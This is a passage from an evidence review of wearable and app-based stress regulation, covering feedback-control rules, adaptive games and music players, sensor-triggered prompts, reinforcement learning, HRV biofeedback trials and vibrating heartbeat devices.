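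RELAX counts roughly the most stressed-looking quarter of a user's own readings on each measure as stress. This adapts to the person, but everyone has a most stressed-looking quarter, even in a relaxing week. RELAX limits this problem with fixed bounds, such as never counting an RMSSD above 50 ms as stress. It can also miss stress in someone who is under strain for weeks, because the strain gradually becomes the standard for comparison.

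A full day of calibration does not solve this either. In the first of two trials by Schwerdtfeger and colleagues, 20 of the 60 participants received at least one sensor-triggered prompt in three days. In the second, which used the same rule, 44 of 50 did. Both groups were mostly healthy students in their early twenties. A stressful calibration day would make the expected RMSSD too low, so the rule would seldom trigger a prompt, which could explain some of the difference.

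### Proportional control

A threshold rule gives the same response to a small excess and a large one. Under proportional control, the size of the action depends on the size of the gap:

action = gain × (target − measurement).

Suppose a music player aims for a pulse of 70 and has a gain of 0.5. At a pulse of 80 it slows the music by 5 beats a minute, and at 72 it slows it by 1. Because the action shrinks along with the gap between the pulse and the target, the pulse can stay above the target. For example, suppose a noisy room raises someone's pulse 10 beats above the target, the gain is 1, and each unit of action lowers the pulse by one beat. The pulse settles 5 beats above the target, because a gap of 5 produces just enough action to cancel the other 5.

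Parnandi, Son and Gutierrez-Osuna (2013), in *A Control-Theoretic Approach to Adaptive Physiological Games*, avoided this by letting the gap set the change in the action:

new difficulty = old difficulty − *k* × (measured arousal − target).

When the gap is zero, the difficulty does not change. The rule was applied to a car-racing game, and arousal was measured by counting brief peaks in skin conductance over 30 seconds. In pilot tests, these peaks followed the game better than heart rate or heart rate variability did.

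Twenty students each played one of three versions of the game, in which higher difficulty meant worse weather, with visibility falling to about 2 metres; random jolts to the steering of up to 90 degrees every half second; or a faster car. The students first played while the game stepped through preset difficulty levels, and each player's average number of peaks became that player's target. The loop then set the difficulty for two five-minute sessions.

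| Version | Effect of difficulty on arousal | Time to peak after a jump in difficulty | Average peaks per 30 seconds, loop on | Mean squared error, loop on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.60 | 35.5 s | 4.6 | 2.75 |
| Steering | 1.99 | 40.3 s | 3.8 | 2.91 |
| Weather | 1.76 | 38.8 s | 3.2 | 2.92 |

Speed had the strongest and quickest effect. But the errors in the last column were large and did not differ significantly between versions. In the speed version, a typical miss was about 1.7 peaks (the square root of 2.75), when the average was 4.6. Parnandi and colleagues compared the three versions with one another, not with a game of fixed difficulty. The study is good evidence that a game can raise arousal, but weaker evidence that the loop held arousal steadier than no loop would have.

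Rani, Sarkar and Liu (2005) set a game's difficulty either by the player's anxiety, easing off when it rose, or by the player's performance. Adjusting difficulty by anxiety challenged players more effectively, improved their performance and lowered their anxiety. Kuikkaniemi and colleagues (2010) tested a shooting game that responded to players' bodily signals, with or without the players' conscious control. Immersion increased significantly only when players had conscious control, which is a reason to doubt that hidden adaptation makes games more absorbing.

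### Runaway and oscillation

The minus sign in the racing game's rule matters a great deal. Suppose a player at 50% difficulty has 6 peaks and a target of 5. The rule changes difficulty by 10 percentage points for each peak of error, and each 10-point change in difficulty changes arousal by 0.8 peaks.

| Pass through the loop | Minus sign: difficulty, peaks | Plus sign: difficulty, peaks |
|---|---|---|
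| Start | 50%, 6.0 | 50%, 6.0 |
| 1 | 40%, 5.2 | 60%, 6.8 |
| 2 | 38%, 5.0 | 78%, 8.2 |
| 3 | 38%, 5.0 | 100%, 10.0 |

With the plus sign, a small excess over the target raises the game's difficulty to its maximum in three passes, and the difficulty stops rising only because it has reached that limit. If a player started slightly below the target, the game would get easier until its difficulty reached zero.

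This happened in a version of *Tetris* that changed the speed of the falling blocks with the player's skin conductance. Its maker recalls in *Personalizing Tech*, a personal web page, that when the game got easier as arousal rose, "nothing much happened". When it got harder as arousal rose, the player grew more nervous, the blocks fell faster still, and the game soon ended. The anecdote includes no measurements, but it fits the arithmetic. The uneventful version may have been working, since a loop that keeps arousal steady gives the player little to notice, but a loop with no effect would look much the same.

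A system can push arousal in the wrong direction even if nobody chose the wrong sign. In the experiment with emotional pictures and sounds mentioned earlier, more arousing material slowed participants' hearts. A system that took the slower pulse to mean calm would make this error if it added stimulation to bring arousal back up.

Delay can destabilize a loop even when the sign is right. Let the gap be 10 beats a minute and let each pass remove 80% of it. Without delay, the gap goes from 10 to 2 to 0.4. Now suppose each correction uses the reading from one pass earlier:

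next gap = current gap − 0.8 × previous gap.

After two readings of 10, the gap goes to 2, −6, −7.6, −2.8, 3.3 and 5.5, because the system keeps correcting for a state that the person has already left. In the simple loop described earlier, which has no delay, the swings grow only if the correction strength exceeds 2. A delay of one pass lowers that limit to 1. A gentler correction of 0.2 gives 10, 10, 8, 6, 4.4 and 3.2, which is slower but does not overshoot.

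In the racing game, arousal took 35 to 40 seconds to peak after a jump in difficulty, and the 30-second count added further lag. In simulations, Parnandi and colleagues found that a high gain made arousal and difficulty oscillate rapidly, while a low gain produced fewer oscillations. They suggest adding an integral term to the rule, which adds up past errors and removes any that persist, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing and can damp the oscillations. They also expect the right settings to change as players improve.

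Some engineers use fuzzy logic, which replaces a single formula with rules such as "if the state is far too low, push hard" and lets several rules apply in part at the same time. Branco, Ehteshami and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Tracking and Regulation of Emotional Valence State From Facial Electromyogram Measurements*, used it to control valence, which they estimated from the electrical activity of a smiling muscle. The controller regulated valence effectively, but only in a simulation built from recordings of 32 people watching music videos. The equation for the simulated person was

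next valence = current valence + noise + surroundings + controller's input.

The controller's input goes straight into the person's valence. With real people, finding a stimulus that does this is most of the problem.

### Learning which songs work

What calms one person may irritate another, so some systems learn from each user's responses. A music player can do this fairly easily because people play the same songs many times. The Affective DJ, an early attempt from 1998, stored the change in skin conductance that followed each song and used it to choose songs meant to relax or arouse the listener. Its makers could not show that it worked, and thought listeners might have tired of hearing a few songs so often.

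Janssen, van den Broek and Westerink (2011), in *Tune in to your emotions*, built a music player that aims to change the listener's valence. It measures finger temperature, which changes slowly and so is less affected by movement than heart rate or skin conductance. The player records how temperature changes during each song and builds a statistical model to predict the change next time. It then selects songs likely to move temperature in the desired direction, so its reward is, in effect, a change in temperature. Janssen and colleagues designed it to work without identifying the listener's emotion because attempts to recognise emotions from body signals had been disappointing.

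The music player relies on skin temperature changing with mood. In a test of this assumption, 24 people listened for eight minutes either to favourite songs that reliably cheered them up or to a sad cello piece. Skin temperature was about 0.7 standard deviations higher with the sad music, so the player treats falling temperature as a sign of a better mood. But the favourite songs were probably livelier than the cello piece, and arousal can itself cool the fingers by narrowing their blood vessels, so the player might be choosing exciting songs rather than pleasant ones. In trials lasting several weeks, the models worked despite everyday noise and large differences between listeners.

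*Directing Physiology and Mood through Music* (van der Zwaag, Janssen and Westerink, 2013) describes a later player that takes the listener's desired mood as its input. According to the University of Groningen (2012), a melancholy listener can ask to stay that way. Each new song starts with values for positivity and energy, based on features such as tempo or on the listener's own ratings. If a cheerful song loses its effect through repetition, the player detects this from the listener's body signals and revises the song's values. The thesis *Music directs your mood* reports an extensive user test in which the choice of music steered skin conductance in the desired direction, at least in relative terms. This is more direct evidence about arousal than the temperature study provides.

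### Just-in-time prompts on trial

A just-in-time adaptive intervention offers brief help, usually through a phone, when the system estimates that the user needs it. *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises* (2025) finds that designers have no established rules for when to intervene or what to offer.

One way to test a rule is a micro-randomized trial, in which the system makes a random choice at many moments, such as whether to send a prompt, rather than assigning each person to a treatment once. Researchers then compare what happens after a prompt with what happens when none is sent. A racing heart tends to slow by itself in both cases, so the comparison accounts for that. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) plans such a trial for mindfulness reminders, using a wearable that classifies users' stress. Its worked example assumes that the reminders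 have no effect at first, that the effect peaks on the fifth day as people learn the exercises, and that it declines as they get used to the reminders. If that is right, a short trial could overstate how well a prompt would work after months of use.

In *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems*, Howe, Morshed and colleagues (2022) followed 86 people for four weeks. Some scheduled their own stress-reduction exercises, while others got prompts when the system judged them to be stressed. The prompted group completed significantly more exercises, but the reduction in stress did not differ significantly between the groups, either right after an exercise or over the whole study. The most demanding exercises reduced stress the most, though participants preferred the easy ones. Participants also wanted some control over the timing.

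Schwerdtfeger and colleagues compared sensor-triggered prompts with prompts at random times. In their first trial, every prompt led to one minute of slow breathing, with four seconds in and six seconds out. Reported stress fell by an average of 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and rumination (repetitive negative thinking) fell by 0.11. Neither fell significantly more after sensor-triggered prompts than after random ones. RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability (HRV), was roughly 15% higher in the ten minutes after a sensor-triggered exercise than in the ten minutes before, but rose only about 2% when the prompt came at a random time. However, RMSSD was about 30% lower before sensor-triggered prompts than before random ones, so it had more room to rise.

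Low readings tend to be followed by higher ones, so some of that rise would have happened anyway. To check for this, the researchers looked at moments that met the trigger rule but led to no prompt, and RMSSD rose less after these. This comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because the moments without a prompt were not chosen at random. Many may have fallen within the hour of silence that follows each sensor trigger, when the person had probably just done an exercise.

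In the second trial, people spent the minute either attending to their breathing or looking at a neutral object. Stress and rumination fell again, and again neither the timing nor the type of exercise made a significant difference. In both trials an exercise followed every prompt, so the results don't show how much stress would have fallen if people had only answered the questions twice. On this evidence, sensors can help people complete exercises and can find moments when HRV has more room to rise. The trials give no good reason to think that sensor timing makes people feel better than other timing.

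### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a system find its own rule by trying actions and repeating those that earn a high reward, a number that the designer defines. According to Gordon, in *Towards Adaptive Stress Reduction Interventions with LLMS*, a student project at the University of Delaware, stress apps have traditionally used methods such as multi-armed bandits to choose timing and content. A bandit keeps an average reward for each action, usually picks the best one, and occasionally tries another in case its estimates are wrong. After the *n*th try of an action, it updates the average:

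new average = old average + (latest reward − old average) / *n*.

Suppose the reward is the drop in heart rate, and nine breathing exercises have lowered it by an average of 4 beats per minute. On the tenth try, heart rate rises by 6, so the reward is −6. The new average reward is 4 + (−6 − 4)/10 = 3.

A basic bandit treats each choice separately. More general reinforcement learning methods also count later rewards, with less weight on distant ones, so they can learn that a fifth prompt in one afternoon will annoy the user and lead them to ignore the sixth. These methods need more data, and data from one person come slowly. RELAX has 179 exercises, so a user who gets three prompts a day would need about two months to try each exercise once.

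RELAX learns from users' ratings of its exercises. Kunas and colleagues gave 46 employees the app for six weeks. In the last three weeks, half received exercises weighted by their own ratings and the other half received exercises weighted by everyone's. Stress did not differ between the two groups, perhaps partly because the ratings reflect satisfaction more than a calm pulse. Three weeks is also a short time to learn one person's tastes among so many exercises, so the trial is weak evidence about whether personalization would work with more data or a shorter list.

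### Affective Agent

A language model can start with some general reasoning instead of learning everything from one user's responses. *Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a system that adjusts a room's lighting, temperature and sound. Every five minutes, a small language model (under a billion parameters) receives a summary of the wearer's body signals, the context, the state of the room and a record of what the system has tried before. It decides whether to intervene, wait or abstain. Before the device acts, the model reviews its reasoning and checks the choice against the user's history and its own confidence.

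The system adapts by updating its memory, while the model doesn't change. It keeps a record of the last five interventions and their apparent effects, along with broader patterns such as "cooling the room helps this person concentrate". It treats a preference as learned only after at least 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity.

Affective Agent learned to match the decisions a simulator defined as correct for made-up users whose true state was known, rather than to maximize a reward. On 1,600 new simulated decisions, two versions of the model chose correctly 78% and 81% of the time, compared with 48% for fixed rules. Memory mattered most for choosing what to adjust. Without it, one version's accuracy at choosing between channels such as lighting and temperature fell from 86% to 61%.

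The fixed rules were at a disadvantage because the simulator's right answers depended on context and history, and the language models were trained on those answers. The comparison therefore shows that a small model can learn a complicated rule, but not that the rule benefits anyone. Mun and colleagues leave that question to studies with real users. The model was also badly calibrated, with its stated confidence differing from its actual accuracy by 26 to 30 percentage points on average. Each decision took 54 to 83 seconds on a small computer. That delay is acceptable for room temperature, which changes slowly, but the developers still recommend rechecking the situation just before acting and discarding outdated decisions.

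### When the reward is the signal

A system that learns from body signals can succeed at changing the signal and do little for the person. Imagine a bandit with three options and these average results, which are invented for illustration:

| Action | Change in pulse | Change in reported stress (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow breathing | −5 | −0.1 |
| Nothing | −4 | 0 |
| A short walk | +10 | −0.5 |

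Suppose a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which action earns the most reward, chooses among actions that include slow breathing, a walk and doing nothing. If the reward is a lower pulse, it settles on slow breathing, even though the pulse would have fallen by four of the same five beats per minute with no intervention. The walk helps the user most but ranks last on this reward. If the designer had left out the option of doing nothing, breathing would look like a clear success. Rewarding RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, could be even worse, because slow breathing raises it directly.

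Trials with real people show that physiological measures and self-reports can give different results. In both trials by Schwerdtfeger and colleagues, sensor timing improved HRV without a matching benefit in how people felt. A bandit rewarded for HRV would have learned to prefer sensor timing, while one rewarded for lower reported stress would have learned little preference for either timing. In the RELAX study, participants reported less chronic stress and less arousal around their latest stressful event, but their LF/HF ratio rose, which the app counts as a sign of stress. The study had no control group, so it isn't clear that the app caused either change.

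The obvious remedy is to base the reward at least partly on what users report, though an employer who pays for the system might prefer a different reward. But every question interrupts the user, and people stop answering. In the two breathing and attention trials, participants answered only 69% and 60% of the prompts, even though the trials lasted just three days. *Enhancing Performance and User Engagement in Everyday Stress Monitoring* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to decide from the user's context when a question is worth asking. This method needed significantly fewer questions and detected stress better than asking at random or standard methods of choosing what to ask.

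## Biofeedback and paced breathing

In heart rate variability (HRV) biofeedback, users regulate their own arousal by breathing slowly, usually at about six breaths a minute. A sensor tracks the pulse, a screen shows heart rate rising and falling, and the user tries to make those swings as large and smooth as possible. Because users know what the device is for and can stop at any time, this training is easier to justify than a system that changes someone's arousal without being asked.

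### Why six breaths a minute

Heart rate rises and falls with each breath because the vagus nerve slows the heart mainly during the out-breath. At a resting rate of 12 to 20 breaths a minute, these swings are fairly small. Slower breathing enlarges them, partly by engaging the baroreflex, which steadies blood pressure. Sensors in the aorta and carotid arteries detect changes in pressure by how far the artery walls stretch. The reflex slows the heart when pressure rises and speeds it up when pressure falls.

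Blood pressure takes time to respond to the heart. Shaffer and Meehan (2020), in *A Practical Guide to Resonance Frequency Assessment for Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback*, put the delay at about five seconds. At six breaths a minute, each breath lasts ten seconds, and the timing works out like this:

1. The person breathes in and the heart speeds up.
2. About five seconds later blood pressure rises, just as the person starts to breathe out.
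3. The baroreflex responds by slowing the heart, which the out-breath is already slowing.
4. Pressure falls about five seconds after that, as the next in-breath begins, and the reflex helps to speed the heart up again.

The breath and the reflex therefore push in the same direction when half a breath lasts as long as the delay:

best rate = 60 / (2 × delay in seconds).

If the reflex has a five-second delay, the best rate is six breaths a minute, and a six-second delay makes it five. At 15 breaths a minute, a breath lasts only four seconds, so a reflex with a five-second delay starts to slow the heart one second into the next in-breath, when breathing is speeding it up. The formula simplifies real circulation, but it shows why a best rate exists and why it varies. Lehrer and Gevirtz (2014), in *Heart rate variability biofeedback*, report that the best rate averages about 5.5 breaths a minute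 and is lower in men and in taller people, who have more blood. Near this rate, the swings in heart rate grow to four to ten times their resting size. This effect is known as resonance, and Lehrer and Gevirtz compare it to the squeal of a microphone held in front of its own loudspeaker.

Large swings in heart rate do not necessarily mean that a person is calm. Lehrer and Gevirtz suggest that regular practice strengthens the baroreflex, and that the vagus nerve carries signals from the body to brain areas involved in emotion. Some evidence supports each idea. After people practised twice a day for about three months, their baroreflex responded more strongly even at rest. In a small study, the brain's electrical response to each heartbeat changed in 12 people trained in HRV biofeedback but not in 13 who learned muscle relaxation. Neither result shows that the bodily change improved anyone's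 mood. *The Importance of Including Psychophysiological Methods in Psychotherapy* also notes that patients can improve without a rise in their resting HRV.

### Finding a person's best rate

To find the best rate, a clinician asks the person to breathe at 6.5, 6, 5.5, 5 and 4.5 breaths a minute, for two minutes each with two-minute rests. The clinician then compares the recordings on six criteria. The most important are how closely heart rate keeps time with the breath and how far it swings. Shaffer and Meehan give the results for a healthy undergraduate (the gaps are converted here from degrees to seconds):

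| Breaths per minute | Swing in heart rate (beats per minute) | Gap between breath and heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 43 | 0.7 s |
| 6.0 | 46 | 0.4 s |
| 5.5 | 49 | 0.2 s |
| 5.0 | 53 | 1.0 s |
| 4.5 | 51 | 1.2 s |

The swing is largest at 5.0 breaths a minute, but the timing is best at 5.5. Shaffer and Meehan suggest choosing between such rates by comfort or by the person's goal, such as lower blood pressure. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the weights given to the six criteria, or shown that two minutes is long enough to measure the two most important ones. For this student the choice makes little difference, since breathing six times a minute gives 87% of the largest swing.

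Some evidence suggests that breathing at exactly one's best rate helps. Steffen, Austin and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Resonance Frequency Breathing on Measures of Heart Rate Variability*, had one group breathe at their best rate for 15 minutes, another at one breath a minute faster, and a third sit quietly. The best-rate group reported the most positive mood. But *Lower breathing frequencies in personalized slow-paced breathing enhance relaxation and reduce arousal* points to a simpler rule, that slower breathing is more relaxing. Its participants breathed at 40%, 60% or 80% of their own spontaneous rate (6, 9 or 12 breaths a minute for someone who normally takes 15), and the slowest pace relaxed them most. Shaffer and Meehan conclude that for most disorders there is no conclusive evidence that finding the best rate improves results.

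Beginners at slow breathing often breathe too deeply, which expels too much carbon dioxide and can make them feel faint. Shallower breaths usually fix this. The risk is more serious for people who breathe fast because a condition such as kidney disease has made their blood too acidic. If they slow their breathing, the acidity can become dangerous. A clinician can ask about such conditions beforehand, but an app that starts a breathing exercise whenever it detects stress may not have this information.

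### Effects on stress and anxiety

Meta-analyses usually report effects as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. On a stress questionnaire with a standard deviation of 7 points, a *g* of 0.83 is a difference of about 6 points, and a *g* of 0.16 is about 1 point.

Those two values come from reviews of the same method. Goessl, Curtiss and Hofmann (2017), in *The effect of heart rate variability biofeedback training on stress and anxiety*, pooled 24 studies and found that people who trained had less stress and anxiety than control groups, with an effect size (*g*) of 0.83. The studies' risk of bias did not significantly change the result, but the studies were small, averaging about 20 trained people each. The trained groups improved over time by almost the same amount, 0.81, which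 suggests that the control groups barely changed. Control groups often do improve, as two trials described below show.

*Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Improves Emotional and Physical Health and Performance* (Lehrer, Kaur and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 58 randomized studies on topics ranging from asthma to basketball, including a few studies of plain paced breathing. Lehrer had helped develop the standard training protocol. The overall effect size was 0.37, or 0.26 without outliers. The effects on perceived stress (0.16, from seven studies) and anxiety (0.19) were smaller and not statistically significant. In studies that aimed to treat anxiety, the effect was 0.56, but it fell to 0.24 and was no longer significant when one outlier was removed.

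Practice at home, which is closest to how people use consumer devices, has weaker support. *Efficacy and Methodology of Remote Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Interventions* (Vann-Adibe, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies in which people practised, on average, for about 22 minutes a day over seven weeks. Training reduced depression (*g* = 0.41, ten studies) but had no significant effect on stress (eight studies) or anxiety (three). The control groups received usual care, a place on a waiting list or nothing, so the trained groups had the advantage of expecting to improve, yet their stress still did not fall significantly more. Only one of the 18 studies had a low risk of bias, and the stress and anxiety results showed signs of publication bias, in which studies with unwelcome results go unpublished. About 17% of the trained groups dropped out, compared with 8% of the controls.

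Differences in participants may explain part of the gap between the reviews. Most of the home studies recruited people for a medical or psychiatric condition rather than for stress, and people who start with little stress have little room to improve. Vann-Adibe and colleagues tested whether more stressed groups benefited more and found a trend but no significant difference. The reviews provide stronger support for a modest benefit for depression than for the large effect on stress that Goessl and colleagues reported.

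### Student trials in 2026

Rudnicki, Joris and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of a Technology-Assisted, Two-Month Breathing Exercise Intervention on Daily Affect*, followed 62 healthy people, mostly students, for two to three months. One group did a breathing exercise for six minutes a day with an app. Another did the same exercise with a different app and a Moonbird, a handheld device that guides breathing by touch. The Moonbird also reads the pulse through the thumb, and its app showed live heart rate, heart rate variability or a measure of how closely heart rate and breathing were synchronized. A control group did no exercises.

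The groups did not differ significantly in daily arousal, daily valence, weekly stress or stress on exam days. Weekly stress fell over the study, including in the control group. People with the Moonbird did not practise significantly more often either. Its maker donated 60 devices but had no role in the study's design or analysis.

With about 20 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only large effects, so its null result doesn't rule out smaller ones. Rudnicki and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. Participants also used box breathing, in which they inhaled, held, exhaled and held again for four seconds each. That makes 3.75 breaths a minute, below the range that produces the largest heart rate swings in most adults. The trial therefore tested a common breathing exercise with feedback added, which is not quite standard HRV biofeedback.

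More hopefully, when people in the Moonbird group did the exercise on a day of high arousal, less of that arousal carried over to the next day, but only if they liked using the device. Rudnicki and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research. The exercise may not explain the difference, because people chose which days to practise, and days with time for breathing exercises may be easier in other ways.

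Panayotova and Velikova (2026), in *Physiological adaptation during heart rate variability biofeedback in young adults*, followed 47 students in medical education for about three months. Those who did HRV biofeedback twice a week reported very large drops in stress, anxiety and depression, of 1.28 to 1.86 standard deviations, but the differences between them and the comparison group had narrowed by the end. Encouragingly, more of the trained students improved by at least 20%, but a group that starts out worse can improve more and still only finish level with the other. In both student studies, the benefit would have seemed much clearer without a comparison group.

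### Whether the feedback matters

A person can breathe six times a minute by watching a clock, so the sensor and screen used in biofeedback are justified only if they work better than the clock.

*Psychophysiological effects of slow-paced breathing at six cycles per minute* (Laborde et al., 2021) describes a study by Wells and colleagues that tested directly whether biofeedback adds to the effects of slow breathing. Of 44 trained musicians, some did 30 minutes of slow breathing with biofeedback, some did it without, and some did neither. While the musicians anticipated a task meant to make them anxious, both breathing groups showed about the same improvement in heart rate variability (HRV) and similar reductions in anxiety. Two longer studies, of 10 and 15 sessions, found greater gains in HRV with biofeedback. But those studies also used biofeedback to find each person's best breathing rate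 and train them at it, so the advantage may have come from the rate instead of the display.

Lehrer and colleagues' review shows how much the comparison group matters. These figures cover all outcomes, not just stress:

| Biofeedback or six-a-minute breathing compared with | Comparisons | *g* | *g* without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list, usual care or sitting quietly | 41 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
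| Other treatments, such as meditation or exercise | 19 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Other breathing exercises | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Placebo, including false biofeedback | 4 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

Most of the benefit disappears when the control group does something active. Biofeedback had a statistically significant advantage over other breathing exercises, but those exercises included fast breathing and deep breathing at no set pace. The result is therefore evidence for breathing slowly, but little evidence for the feedback itself. The placebo comparison tests feedback more directly, but it included only three or four studies and was not significant with or without the outlier. In the only two studies that compared paced breathing without feedback to an inactive control, the effect was 0.38, which was not significant but was about the same as for biofeedback.

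Sham feedback, which looks real but does not reflect the user's body, would make a better test. It is hard to make convincing, because someone who takes a deep breath and sees no change on the screen may guess that the display is fake. If the sham group follows a slow pacer, it also gets the slow breathing that may produce the benefit. *Novel Methodological Tools for Behavioral Interventions* proposes a sham control for HRV biofeedback, and *Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Training Can Improve Menopausal Symptoms and Psychological Well-Being*, a trial with breast cancer survivors, describes a severe lack of adequate control conditions that involve breathing.

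Presenting the biofeedback display in virtual reality does not seem to make it more effective. In the meta-analysis *Virtual reality biofeedback interventions for treating anxiety*, two trials found lower anxiety with virtual reality biofeedback than in waiting-list groups, but the average difference was not significant. The one trial with an active control found almost no difference (*g* = −0.01).

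Feedback might still help people breathe correctly or persuade them that the exercise is working. Vann-Adibe and colleagues conclude that adjusting one's breathing to produce the largest heart-rate swings on a live display raises HRV more than finding the best breathing rate beforehand and keeping to it. But their estimates were 0.49 and 0.40, each with a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. On present evidence, a free pacing app is a reasonable substitute for biofeedback for most people who want to feel calmer.

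### What people keep without the device

Part of what people learn is how to breathe slowly without discomfort. *Training of paced breathing at 0.1 Hz improves CO2 homeostasis and relaxation* found that training helped people keep their carbon dioxide in balance and relax during the exercise. This skill may not take long to acquire. The studies in Lehrer and colleagues' review used between one and 40 sessions, and the number of sessions made no significant difference to the benefit. Lehrer and colleagues suggest that very short training may be enough, because people can then use the technique whenever they need it. The same result would appear if much of the benefit came from expecting to improve.

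A single session has a brief aftereffect at best. Laborde and colleagues cite a study in which RMSSD, the short-term measure of HRV, returned to its starting level immediately after 15 minutes of slow breathing. The review *How Breath-Control Can Change Your Life* describes 30-minute sessions after which total HRV stayed high while people rested and breathed normally, but the training did not change their scores on a relaxation questionnaire.

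Less is known about which effects last for months. In the home studies that Vann-Adibe and colleagues reviewed, participants typically returned the device and filled in the final questionnaires at the same visit, so the results describe people who were still using it. In one of the reviewed studies, Tatschl and colleagues followed psychiatric patients for a year and described the improvement in autonomic function as short-term. The stronger resting baroreflex after three months of practice is the best sign of a lasting bodily change, but it could fade when practice stops.

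None of these trials tested whether people come to rely on the device. To find out, researchers could train everyone with it, take it away from a randomly chosen half, and compare how well the two groups handle stress some months later. Reliance on a pacer seems unlikely to be a serious problem, since people can keep the same pace by counting to five on each in-breath and out-breath. Prompts to start the exercise are harder to replace, because a user who is prompted at every sign of stress may get little practice at noticing when to use it.

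### Whether watching a stress score causes anxiety

A stress score could make its reader more stressed. Someone who sees a high score may worry, which raises their pulse and then their next score. This would be positive feedback in the sense used earlier, and a false alarm could start it.

Rudnicki and colleagues' trial offers indirect evidence against a large effect. Weekly stress averaged 26.9 in the group that could see live heart data and 27.0 in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 120. Average daily arousal was higher in the group with heart data (46.8 against 40.4 out of 100), but the difference was not significant. The trial was also a mild test, because people saw the display for only a few minutes a day while doing something calming, and anyone who reported an anxiety disorder was excluded. An all-day score on a wrist device could affect someone who already worries about their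 heart quite differently.

In the study of 30-minute sessions, people trained with biofeedback reported fewer unwanted effects of relaxing, such as anxiety, intrusive thoughts and fear of losing control, than people who breathed normally. But Vann-Adibe and colleagues found that stress outcomes tended to be worse in the trained group, by about half a standard deviation, in the three studies that measured stress and showed feedback through a phone app or other software. One used virtual reality for migraine, another involved people with depression and the third involved teenage athletes, so the software or the participants could explain the result as easily as worry about the readings.

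To test directly how seeing a stress score affects users, researchers could give all participants the same watch and randomly hide the score from half of them. Until someone runs this test, a sensible precaution is to let users turn off the score and keep the breathing exercise, which works without it.

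## Slow heartbeats, false feedback and nerve stimulation

Breathing exercises require attention, and people have little to spare while giving a speech or sitting an exam. Some wearables are designed to change arousal without requiring attention. One kind taps a heartbeat-like rhythm on the wrist, usually slower than the wearer's pulse, and another sends a weak electric current into the ear. Wearers don't have to learn anything, and in several of the experiments below they didn't know what the device was for.

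### Valins's false heartbeat

In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed 60 male students pictures of seminude women while playing them fake heartbeat sounds. Most of the men thought the heartbeats were their own. The sounds changed speed for some pictures and stayed steady for others, and the men tended to find a woman more attractive if the beat had changed, even when it had slowed down. Valins told some of the men that the sounds were meaningless noise, and the sounds had little effect on them.

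The men who believed the sounds seem to have inferred that they liked a picture if their heart had reacted to it. But Valins measured liking, which is closer to valence than to arousal. His experiment shows that a false heartbeat can change a judgment, not that it can calm anyone.

*Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 experiments, including Valins's, in which people received signals about their bodies during an emotional experience without having to control the signals. Most of the experiments found some effect. Sun and colleagues concluded that its size depends partly on how the experimenter explains the signal and on whether the signal is genuine. However, they rated only four experiments as good, 19 as fair and two as poor. Most used sounds and only three used touch, so the older literature provides little evidence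 about a watch that vibrates.

### Two explanations for a calming beat

One explanation for a calming effect, from Valins, is that people mistake the beat for their own heartbeat. Costa's *Boostmeup* describes a smartwatch app that relies on this mistake. Stress speeds up the heart, and people judge how anxious they are partly by noticing this. If they feel a slow beat on the wrist, they may conclude that they are calmer than they thought and worry less.

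The other explanation is entrainment, the tendency of one rhythm to fall in step with another. Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, point out that the tempo of a song can alter a listener's breathing and heart rate, and that choir singers' hearts speed up and slow down together. If a beat on the wrist works this way, the wearer doesn't have to believe anything about it or even attend to it.

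The choir is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who sing in unison also breathe in unison, and breathing changes heart rate. A weak rhythm also tends to synchronize another only when their speeds are close, and these devices tap 20% or 30% slower than the heart. It therefore seems unlikely that the heart matches the taps beat for beat. It is more plausible that slow rhythms make people less aroused in general.

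There is also a duller possibility. Any gentle buzzing might distract people from their worries, whatever its speed. Four experiments could help to separate these accounts:

| Experiment | If people take the beat for their own heart | If the body responds to the rhythm | If vibration is a distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow beat that people know is not their heart | Weaker effect | Still calming | Still calming |
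| Fast beat | More arousal | More arousal | Still calming |
| Irregular buzzes that people take as a sign of calm | Calming | No effect | Calming |
| Slow beat during sleep | No effect | Calming | No effect |

Researchers have built equipment that could run the harder tests. In *Perception of arousal in social anxiety*, a small box on the chest buzzed for five seconds about once a minute during a conversation. The experimenters said that a sensor on the neck was detecting heart rate, blushing, sweating and trembling. Nine buzzes in eight minutes have no heartbeat-like rhythm for the body to follow, so this kind of set-up can test the effect of what people think the buzzes mean, separately from any effect of rhythm. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Closed-Loop Vibration Stimulation on Heart Rhythm during Naps*, applied vibration to people while they slept, when they could hardly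 reason about whose heartbeat it was. Researchers tested the best-known wrist devices in simpler ways.

### EmotionCheck and doppel

In 2016, Costa and colleagues tested a wristband called EmotionCheck on 67 students who had to give a presentation. For some students it vibrated at a constant 60 beats a minute, while one of the four groups felt their true heartbeat and another felt no vibration. According to *Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention* (Zhao, Arora and colleagues, 2024), the experimenters told students that the slow beat was their real heart rate, and those who felt it reported less anxiety than those who felt no vibration.

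The slow-beat group had both a slow rhythm and a false belief, so either could explain the result of this comparison. Comparing the slow-beat group with the true-heartbeat group doesn't separate the two explanations either. Both groups thought they were feeling their own hearts, but a nervous speaker's heart beats fast, so the groups differed in the rhythm they felt and also in what they could infer from it about themselves.

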